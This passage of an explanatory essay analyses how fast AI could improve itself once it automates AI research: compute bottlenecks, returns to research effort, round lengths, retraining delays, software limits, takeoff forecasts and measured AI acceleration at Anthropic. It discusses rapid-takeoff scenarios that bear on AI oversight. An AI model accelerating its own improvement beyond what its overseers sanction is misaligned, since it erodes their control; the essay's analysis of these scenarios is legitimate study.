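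This reply shows that past rates don't set a limit, but not how fast progress on fixed compute would be. Academic groups have long had a reason to look for methods that work at small scale, and their progress has still been slower, though they have had far fewer researchers than an automated company would. The reply would be more convincing if a well-funded team had improved small training runs at the 2.5-fold rate for several years.

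### Getting more out of each experiment

Forethought accepts that a fixed stock of chips would slow an explosion but expects researchers to find ways around the shortage. Chan and colleagues, including Forethought's Tom Davidson, list several: learning more from small experiments, reducing the compute each experiment uses, switching to less compute-intensive methods, and finding improvements that require no experiments.

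Developers can already learn a good deal about large models from small experiments. They can train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how a much larger model will perform. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-scale one, developers can test a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips.

But this advantage has to keep growing. Whitfill and Wu represent it by a number, *x*, which multiplies the number of useful experiments. Any constant *x*, even 1,000, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Suppose experiments are the only limit on research. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubles *x*, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. If each doubling raises *x* by only 41 percent, *r* has to be above 2. If *x* stays the same, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find.

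AI might well get better at learning from small tests, since this depends largely on careful design and analysis. But small tests are least informative about the improvements that matter most at large scale. A single small test of the transformer would have shown only a modest gain. A series of small tests could have shown the gain rising with size, but the developer would still have had to guess whether it would keep rising at scales thousands of times as large. Better small tests would therefore help with methods whose benefits change smoothly with scale, but would help less with methods that behave differently in large models.

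Forethought's main example of a workaround for a fixed stock of chips is experiments that use less compute. Better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so they could continue to do so during an intelligence explosion. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many tests on such models with the same chips.

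Whether this helps depends on what the developer does with the compute it saves. Suppose its chips allow ten tests a year at the level of its best model, and efficiency then doubles. It can now run twenty tests at the old level. But if it uses the new method to train a better model with the same amount of compute as before, a test at the new model's level takes as much compute as an old test did, so it can still run only ten. Whitfill and Wu note in a footnote, and Chan and colleagues repeat, that greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for research and training in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

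The reply works if researchers can find the next improvement by experimenting on models at the old level of capability, but not if they have to test every improvement on the newest model. Research on less capable models probably stays useful for a while and becomes less informative as the best models improve, but nobody has measured how quickly.

**Better choice of experiments** is the most direct contribution extra researchers can make. Suppose a company can run 100 tests a month and 1% of the ideas it tests work, so it finds one improvement a month. With a hundred times as many researchers, it has 10,000 ideas to choose from, about 100 of which would work. If it chooses at random, it still finds one improvement a month. If AI can pick well enough for one test in ten to succeed, the company finds ten. Even with perfect judgement it can't find more than 100, because it can run only 100 tests.

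In this example, choosing experiments better could speed up progress by up to a hundredfold, which is more than a hard takeoff requires. If one test in five already succeeds, it can speed up progress at most fivefold. The limit depends on how often experiments fail today, which AI companies could measure. Once almost every test succeeds, further gains have to come from more important ideas or from tests that cover several ideas at once.

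AI's judgement about research seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025. This win rate doesn't show how many experiments the better judgement would save.

Some improvements need few experiments. An AI can rewrite the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip, then check within minutes whether the new versions are correct and faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* mentions Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. Such gains are useful but often limited. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a program that already uses half of a chip's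 capacity can become at most twice as fast.

These workarounds make a *σ* of zero hard to believe, because researchers who can choose among more ideas and design smaller tests will get at least some extra progress out of the same chips. But the workarounds don't establish that *σ* is above 1, since each could give a large gain at first and then run out. A burst of progress on fixed chips therefore looks more likely than an acceleration that continues through many doublings. Whether the burst would be big enough for a hard takeoff depends on how much progress the workarounds can add before they run out.

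### When chips improve as well

Holding the stock of chips fixed isolates what software can do alone. In reality, AI could also help design chips, run factories and earn money to buy more hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which these feedback loops reinforce one another. Research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

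A simplified version with only software and chips shows how this changes the condition. Let the number of AI researchers be proportional to software efficiency times computing power, and let the researchers do all the work in both fields. When research effort doubles, software eventually doubles *r*(software) times and chips double *r*(chips) times. Both kinds of doubling add researchers, so progress accelerates if:

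*r*(software) + *r*(chips) > 1

If *r* is 0.7 for software, the software loop alone fizzles out. With chips included, the combined loop accelerates as long as *r* for chips is above 0.3. Bloom and colleagues' data gave an *r* of about 5 for chips, which is far above 0.3, although that figure includes spending on equipment as well as labour.

The combined loop can also accelerate despite the compute bottleneck. Suppose software research can grow only as fast as the compute for experiments, while chip research depends only on the number of AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r*(chips) × (1 + *r*(software)) is above 1. With an *r* of 0.7 for software, *r* for chips has to be above about 0.59. If chip research is short of compute too, as it may be given how much Intel's engineers relied on simulations, *r* for chips has to be above 1. So a shortage of compute that would stop a software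 explosion could just delay a combined one until better chips arrived.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough, subjective odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops that seem most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, because they depend on factories.

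In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and their colleagues calculate that growth would become explosive if AI could do 13 percent of the tasks in every sector of the economy, including research. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in chip research count for several times as much as tasks in ordinary production, because returns in chip research have diminished more slowly than elsewhere.

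The 13 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks. The calculation assumes that *σ* between human and AI tasks is 1, so tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. With a lower *σ*, as in Tadepalli's model, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks quickly for growth to remain explosive. Growth just above the threshold can also take many decades to become fast, as in Moravec's equation when *p* is slightly above 1.

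Davidson and colleagues also simulate a faster case, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. In this case, growth becomes infinite within six years. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't do. A six-year takeoff would be soft overall, but its final part could be as fast as a hard takeoff if no physical limits slowed it.

If experiments were the only limit on software research, hardware would hold it back. To run six times as many experiments of the same size, a company would need six times the compute. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, largely because companies keep buying more. A sixfold increase takes about a year and a half at that rate, or almost two years at Li's more recent figure of 2.6-fold. If the company could only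 replace its chips with better ones at the pace of Moore's law, the same increase would take more than five years.

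## How long each round of improvement takes, and where it stops

An improvement to AI doesn't speed up AI research until the improved AI is doing the research. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*, measured from one AI system to the successor that takes over its work. The doubling time depends on both the generation time and how much each round achieves. A two-month round that quadruples an AI's ability has the same doubling time as a one-month round that doubles it.

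### Shorter doublings in rounds of fixed length

The doubling time can shrink even if every round takes as long as the last. In the earlier example, software first doubled in three months, each doubling needed 50 percent more work than the one before, and every doubling immediately added researchers. The table below compares that version with one in which a company puts a new model to work only once every three months.

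| Time | Gain if researchers improve at every doubling | Gain if they improve every three months | Doubling time over the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2× | 2× | 3 months |
| 6 months | 5.4× | 4.7× | 2.5 months |
| 9 months | 29× | 15× | 1.8 months |
| 12 months | infinite | 70× | 1.3 months |
| 15 months | – | 700× | 27 days |
| 18 months | – | 27,000× | 17 days |

Waiting for new models delays the thousandfold gain from the twelfth month to the sixth round and keeps the improvement from becoming infinite. Even so, software improves about 1,800-fold in the last nine months, more than the thousandfold gain assumed in the earlier examples of a hard takeoff.

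### When growth can become infinite

Most equations for self-improvement treat feedback as instant, so that even the smallest improvement immediately contributes to the next. Ord compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to complete each loop, and the volume rises in steps too short for people to notice. A continuous equation describes that well enough, but it is less suitable for AI, where a round of improvement can take months.

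A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. If AI improves in separate rounds, infinitely many of them would have to fit into a limited time. Ord proves that growth becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The rounds shorten so quickly that the lengths of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total.
2. Ability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

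Solomonoff's doublings, each taking half as long as the one before, meet the first condition, but not every series of shrinking rounds does. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length eventually exceeds any number of years.

Ord uses two examples to show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each multiplies the AI's ability *A* by 2^*A*, but its ability never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster (the *n*th lasts 1/*n*^1.01), and the AI's ability does reach infinity in a finite time, even though each round adds only 1/*n* to it.

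Whether an AI's ability becomes infinite in a finite time is a poor guide to how fast it improves. If both AIs start with an ability of 1 and a first round of one year, then after four rounds, or about two years, the first AI's ability is a number with 620 digits, while the second's is about 3. Anyone living through both would call the first an explosion. The second AI becomes infinitely capable after about 100.6 years, but after 99 years it has improved only about 400-fold.

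So the theorem limits the shape of a takeoff but doesn't rule out a hard one. Ord makes the same point with a case where the speed-up stays constant. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

An infinity is also hard to predict from measurements, because both of the theorem's conditions concern infinitely many rounds, and a few rounds can neither establish nor rule them out. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, its growth would be accelerating, but its ability would never become infinite if the pattern continued. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, likewise warns that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

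A measure of AI progress can become infinite because of the scale it uses, even if AI's abilities remain limited. Ord points out that METR's time horizon would become infinite if AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks METR tests. Such an AI could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

### The shortest possible round

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite its harness in seconds, but a better way to pretrain models takes months to produce benefits, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fast rounds improve only a small part of the system. An AI that only redesigned its own harness would probably soon run out of useful changes.

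If rounds have a minimum length, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. While people do the research, AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the rounds shorten and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a new, much faster exponential. It finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. A hard takeoff could happen during the faster exponential phase, without any further acceleration. If the shortest round took five weeks and each one doubled the AI's ability, ten rounds would increase it about a thousandfold in less than a year.

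In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. His doubts rest partly on the theorem, but he also thinks that choosing experiments and inventing new designs may limit research more than coding does, and that progress could flatten as the work becomes more complex.

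### How long training takes

Large training runs often take up to 90 days, according to a comment by a member of Epoch AI under the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. Epoch AI finds that runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. If that trend continued, they would reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would not be worthwhile.

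The nine-month limit exists because a developer that wants the best model by a certain date must choose between starting early to train for longer and starting later with better methods and chips. If software improves threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, together they improve about fourfold. The best training length is one year divided by the natural logarithm of that combined gain, which is 8.6 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than an 8.6-month run that started later and finished on the same day.

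Faster progress makes shorter training runs worthwhile. If software progress became ten times as fast and the stock of chips stayed fixed, the same formula would put the longest sensible run at about 33 days. The chips would perform only about a third as many operations as in a 90-day run, but software improving at that pace would make up the difference in about another month. Today's three-month runs are therefore partly an economic choice, and a company would have good reason to shorten them during an intelligence explosion.

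Release dates are a poor guide to how long it takes to build each generation of a model. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's average interval between major models fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second. But that average covers several kinds of model. Versions of one kind, Claude Opus, came out about two months apart, on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September. Even that interval doesn't show how long it takes to build a successor from scratch, because a company can train several models at once or release an older model after more training.

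Many improvements don't require a new model. A developer can give an existing one better tools and instructions, train it further for a short time, or compress it to make it faster. The developer can then use the improved version in the research within days or even minutes. It is unclear how far AI could get this way without a new round of pretraining, because the gains from improving the same underlying model probably shrink.

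### Whether retraining slows the loop

If each generation has to be trained from scratch, training could take up most of each round of improvement. Forethought replies that developers can divide an efficiency gain between better models and faster training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could use a factor of 3 to finish the run in a third of the time and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model.

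Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration. It starts from a rough guess that software has to double five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole loop to become twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which takes a sixth doubling. The acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold gain in capability would take about 6.9 months instead of 5.8.

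Retraining causes a proportionally larger delay when progress accelerates quickly. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise that to two doublings, and the thousandfold gain would take 3.4 months instead of 2.

This calculation assumes that developers have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while training still takes 100 days. Software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The company splits its training chips evenly between looking for better methods and continuing to train its AI. The table below shows how long each version of the model takes to reach infinity.

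| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 (with a faster start) | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining now makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. A long first training run builds up so much effective compute that even much better methods need time to add noticeably to it. In the model, the total effective compute behind the AI grows only 1.6-fold in the first 60 days of further training, but by 200 days it is roughly a hundred times its starting value and rising quickly.

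Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when AI takes over, unless improvements that need no retraining are large. That seems reasonable, but the model assumes that the AI trains continuously and that each day's training immediately makes the researchers better. If the company had to finish training each new AI before using it, the early gains would probably arrive even later. By Ord's theorem, growth could then become infinite only if the training runs kept getting shorter fast enough for their total length to be finite.

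### How far software could improve

Even an accelerating loop will eventually run out of improvements. For example, no software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for improvement would remain when AI first automates AI research, and they begin by comparing AI with human learning.

By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28, which is 10,000 times as many. Because both numbers are uncertain, they allow for a gap of between 100-fold and a million-fold. Closing it would only make AI as efficient a learner as a person, so they then consider how much better than human learning could get:

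- **More experience:** A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion moments of experience in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently with far more data for their size. If the same were true of brains, more data could make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient.
- **Better lessons:** People spend only a small part of their lives studying what their work requires, often from poor material. More relevant data could add a factor of 3 to 10, and better-quality data another 3 to 300.
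- **Better algorithms:** Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each connection can learn only from its neighbours. Removing such constraints could add a factor of 3 to 100.

With a few smaller items, these factors multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10^10 because some gains may overlap. Together with the gap between AI and human learning, this leaves room for software to become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient. They assume effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so they equate this range with 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

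They admit that this involves a lot of guesswork. The largest measured improvement they mention is a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2, an early language model. Even their lowest estimate is 10,000 times as large.

Progress could also stop well before these limits. Ord notes that the best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and that a system could become too complex to keep improving. Data may also become a problem, because developers now get much of their best data from people, for example by paying experts to demonstrate difficult tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* says that AI above the human level would have to produce better data than any that exists, and that this would slow an explosion. But it argues that progress probably wouldn't stop, because AI can already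 learn to outperform people by practising on tasks that a computer can score.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden combine the limits with two other uncertain quantities. One is the initial speed-up in software progress when 30 fast AI copies replace each researcher. The other is *r*, for which they use their range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers thought that such a workforce would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, averaging about 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, software progress would have to speed up tenfold to produce that average. When the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden use a lower middle value of 8, in a range from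 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements by then.

They ran their model many times with random values from these ranges, holding compute constant. A "year of progress" means the amount of progress made in a year at recent rates, when both software and compute were growing.

| Total AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
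|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent and advise against trusting more than one significant digit. They also assume that AI has fully automated the research, that nobody pauses it for safety or legal reasons, and that extra effective compute keeps improving AI as much as before.

Three years of progress at their assumed rate is a thousandfold gain in effective compute, the same as in the earlier examples of a one-year takeoff. But that may not be enough to get from human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what a millionfold gain, or six years of progress, would bring. The AI workforce would have a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. The gap in ability between each copy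 and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and an average one. That lead is still much smaller than a human's lead over a mouse. If "far superhuman" requires a lead that large, even six years of progress in one year would fall short.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows the results of Davidson and Houlden's equations with one assumption changed at a time. With every assumption at its middle value, the fastest year contains 4.4 years of progress.

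| Assumption | Low value | Progress in the fastest year | High value | Progress in the fastest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.0 years | 3.6 | 11 years |
| Initial speed-up | 2× | 1.3 years | 32× | 6.7 years |
| Room before the limits of software | 6 years | 3.4 years | 16 years | 5.2 years |
| Faster progress from doubling the researchers | 11% | 4.3 years | 52% | 4.5 years |

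The returns to research effort (*r*) matter most. At an *r* of 3.6, software progress stops only when it reaches its limit, after about eight months. The initial speed-up matters second most, and it can produce a great deal of progress without an explosion. If *r* were exactly 1, software progress would never accelerate after the initial speed-up, but any speed-up of more than sixfold would still fit three years of AI progress into one.

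The middle case depends mostly on this jump. Software starts out doubling about every 11 days, speeds up to doubling every 9 days, and then slows down. Making ten years of progress in one year would require much stronger acceleration and enough room for software to improve. In 40 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software has less than ten years of progress left, so that outcome is impossible whatever the value of *r*.

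The table does not show the model's assumption that *r* falls steadily from the start. In the middle case, *r* drops below 1 after about 15 doublings, with more than four fifths of the possible doublings remaining. If *r* instead stayed at 1.2 until software reached its limit, all 11 years of progress would take about ten and a half months. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. Measuring today's *r* more accurately would answer only part of the question, because the result also depends on how long *r* stays above 1.

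Retraining makes no meaningful difference to the forecast. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it. But this version of the forecasting model assumes that developers shorten their training runs whenever progress speeds up. If a run still took three months, only one could finish within four months. Three years of progress in that time, which has a 41 percent chance in the forecast, would then depend on a single new AI model and on improvements that need no retraining.

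Davidson and Houlden also tested a gradual start, in which AI's boost to research grows to full strength over five years. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is then 59 percent, and the chance of at least ten rises to 32 percent. This version starts with less advanced software, so it uses a higher *r* and a greater distance to the limits, which probably explains the increase.

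## What AI has contributed to AI research so far

Most estimates of how fast a software loop could run assume that AI does all the research, but today's AI does only part of it. To judge how close we are to that loop, we need to know how much of the work AI does, how much that speeds up research, and whether the pace would keep rising without more chips or people. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research much, and even a large speedup doesn't necessarily make progress self-sustaining.

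### The share of the work

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The other lines include automatically generated code, so people typed less than a fifth by hand. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

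The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote at most a fifth of that, they wrote at most 1.6 times as much as before, and nearly all the growth came from Claude. Some of it was work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

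The share of research work that Claude leads is a stricter measure, because it counts only work that Claude completes with at most high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

OpenAI published its own indicators in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with other sources, when they state that the best AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. They also quote OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google as saying the same of almost all work involving code. The share of work that uses AI can approach 100 percent while people still make most of the decisions.

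### Why 80 percent of the work need not mean five times the speed

Suppose a research project would take people 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work. If AI did its part instantly and perfectly, the project would take 20 days, which is five times as fast. That is the upper limit, and several ordinary factors make the actual speedup smaller.

| What AI does | Length of the project | Speed-up |
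|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 days | 1× |
| 80% of the work, instantly | 20 days | 5× |
| 80% of the work, at five times human speed | 36 days | 2.8× |
| The same, and people spend 10 days checking it | 46 days | 2.2× |
| 80% of the coding, instantly, where coding is 40% of the work | 68 days | 1.5× |

The last row is closest to Anthropic's 80 percent, which measures code, not research as a whole. AI's part of the work is also unlikely to be instant, because it includes experiments that take as long as before.

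People can recover some of the loss by supervising several projects at once. In the fourth row, each project needs 30 days of human time, so a researcher with enough chips could finish 3.3 times as many projects as before. But each project would still take 46 days. That matters for takeoff because each improvement in a loop can start only after the results of the previous one are in.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. In a 2025 experiment mentioned by Cunningham and colleagues, Joel Becker and colleagues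 found that AI made software engineers less productive, at a time when many people already felt that it helped them.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI does best when someone else has set a goal that a computer can score. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so we shouldn't expect a similar gain on a real training run, but it is fair to use them to compare models with each other and with people.

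Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant matching the weak supervisor's performance, and 100 percent meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

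The results are mixed when AI also has to come up with the research idea. Chan and colleagues describe an early proof of concept in which an automated system did a whole project, from idea to experiments to written paper. Reviewers accepted the paper for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, which shows that it was competent but not that its idea was important.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies with contrasting findings. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

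Four attempts are a small sample, but newer models also fail at some research work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days to complete.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. In the result mentioned earlier, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers 64 percent of the time, but Anthropic had picked those 129 moments because the researcher had gone off course. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. So the 64 percent is evidence that Claude's judgement has improved since earlier models, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

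AI can still speed up research without inventing new methods, because people can supply the ideas while AI tests them faster. Anthropic argues that major new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from work AI already does well: scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. How much faster research gets depends on how soon the company runs short of ideas worth testing.

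### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence of an overall speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

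Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes other developers' models, the figure drops to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR says it would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not apply to more complex work.

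METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The central figures imply that Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the extra help from AI.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The arrival of reasoning models may also explain part of the change. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, and that the best description was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. METR's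 comparison period starts six months before the first reasoning models appeared, so the earlier pace may include some of the slower trend.

Some speed-up therefore looks likely, and a factor of two is a reasonable central guess. Many people expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

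Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra (2026) reasons in three steps:

1. Part of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs, which have not sped up. Software has to make up the difference, so it must progress about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
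2. Software research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the speed-up needed to keep the new pace is perhaps 10 times.

She notes that this is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff now informally report for their internal models. Both numbers are very uncertain, so their agreement is weak support. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour only has to be about 5 times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's own estimate, made when staff reported a fourfold gain, implies that labour has to be about 40 times as fast.

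If METR is right, the pace is already close to that of the one-year takeoff considered earlier. Effective compute would grow 225-fold a year instead of fifteenfold, and a thousandfold gain would take about 15 months instead of two and a half years. Larger training runs would contribute a factor of 5 to the yearly growth, and software a factor of 45, up from 3. No published measurement of software efficiency shows such a jump, so either the company has made efficiency gains it hasn't published or the index has risen for other reasons.

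### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But the threshold only measures speed, so a company could meet it and then stay at twice the old pace or fall back.

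Cunningham and colleagues' threshold tests whether the acceleration would continue without more people or compute. Their required gain of 15 percent in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's index comes from three steps:

- **From research to efficiency.** Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so each doubling of effort has brought about one doubling of efficiency (an *r* of 1).
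- **From efficiency to capability.** Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- **From capability back to research.** For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort. That comes to about 15 percent per point, or 17 percent if the gains compound.

There is almost no data on the last step. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9 percent per point, based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. That estimate is generous because it treats a gain in human labour as a gain in all research effort. If labour and compute each make up half of research, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the estimate falls to about 4 percent per point.

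The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of software progress ranging from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The next table shows their calculation repeated for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 20% |
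| 3× | 1 | 17% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 14% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 8% |

The 9 percent gain would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself at the highest estimate of software progress, but far too small at the lower ones. The loop probably can't sustain itself yet, since the 9 percent is likely an overestimate, but the margin isn't wide.

The gain per point may also be rising, as Cunningham and colleagues expect. Between March and November 2026, the multiple that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about 4 to about 12. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the models would have improved by about nine points in that time, a gain of 13 percent per point. The gain would be smaller if Anthropic's models improved faster than the trend, or if labour is only half of research. Part of the increase may also come from how the figures were collected, since the March figure comes from a poll and the later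 one from informal reports.

Even passing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues cite an "apple-picking" model, by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which AI working alone quickly makes the improvements within its reach and then slows down. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic also redacted that analysis.

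### Forecasts of full automation

Several forecasts have AI automating most or all AI research within about two years. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's internal figures on research automation. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

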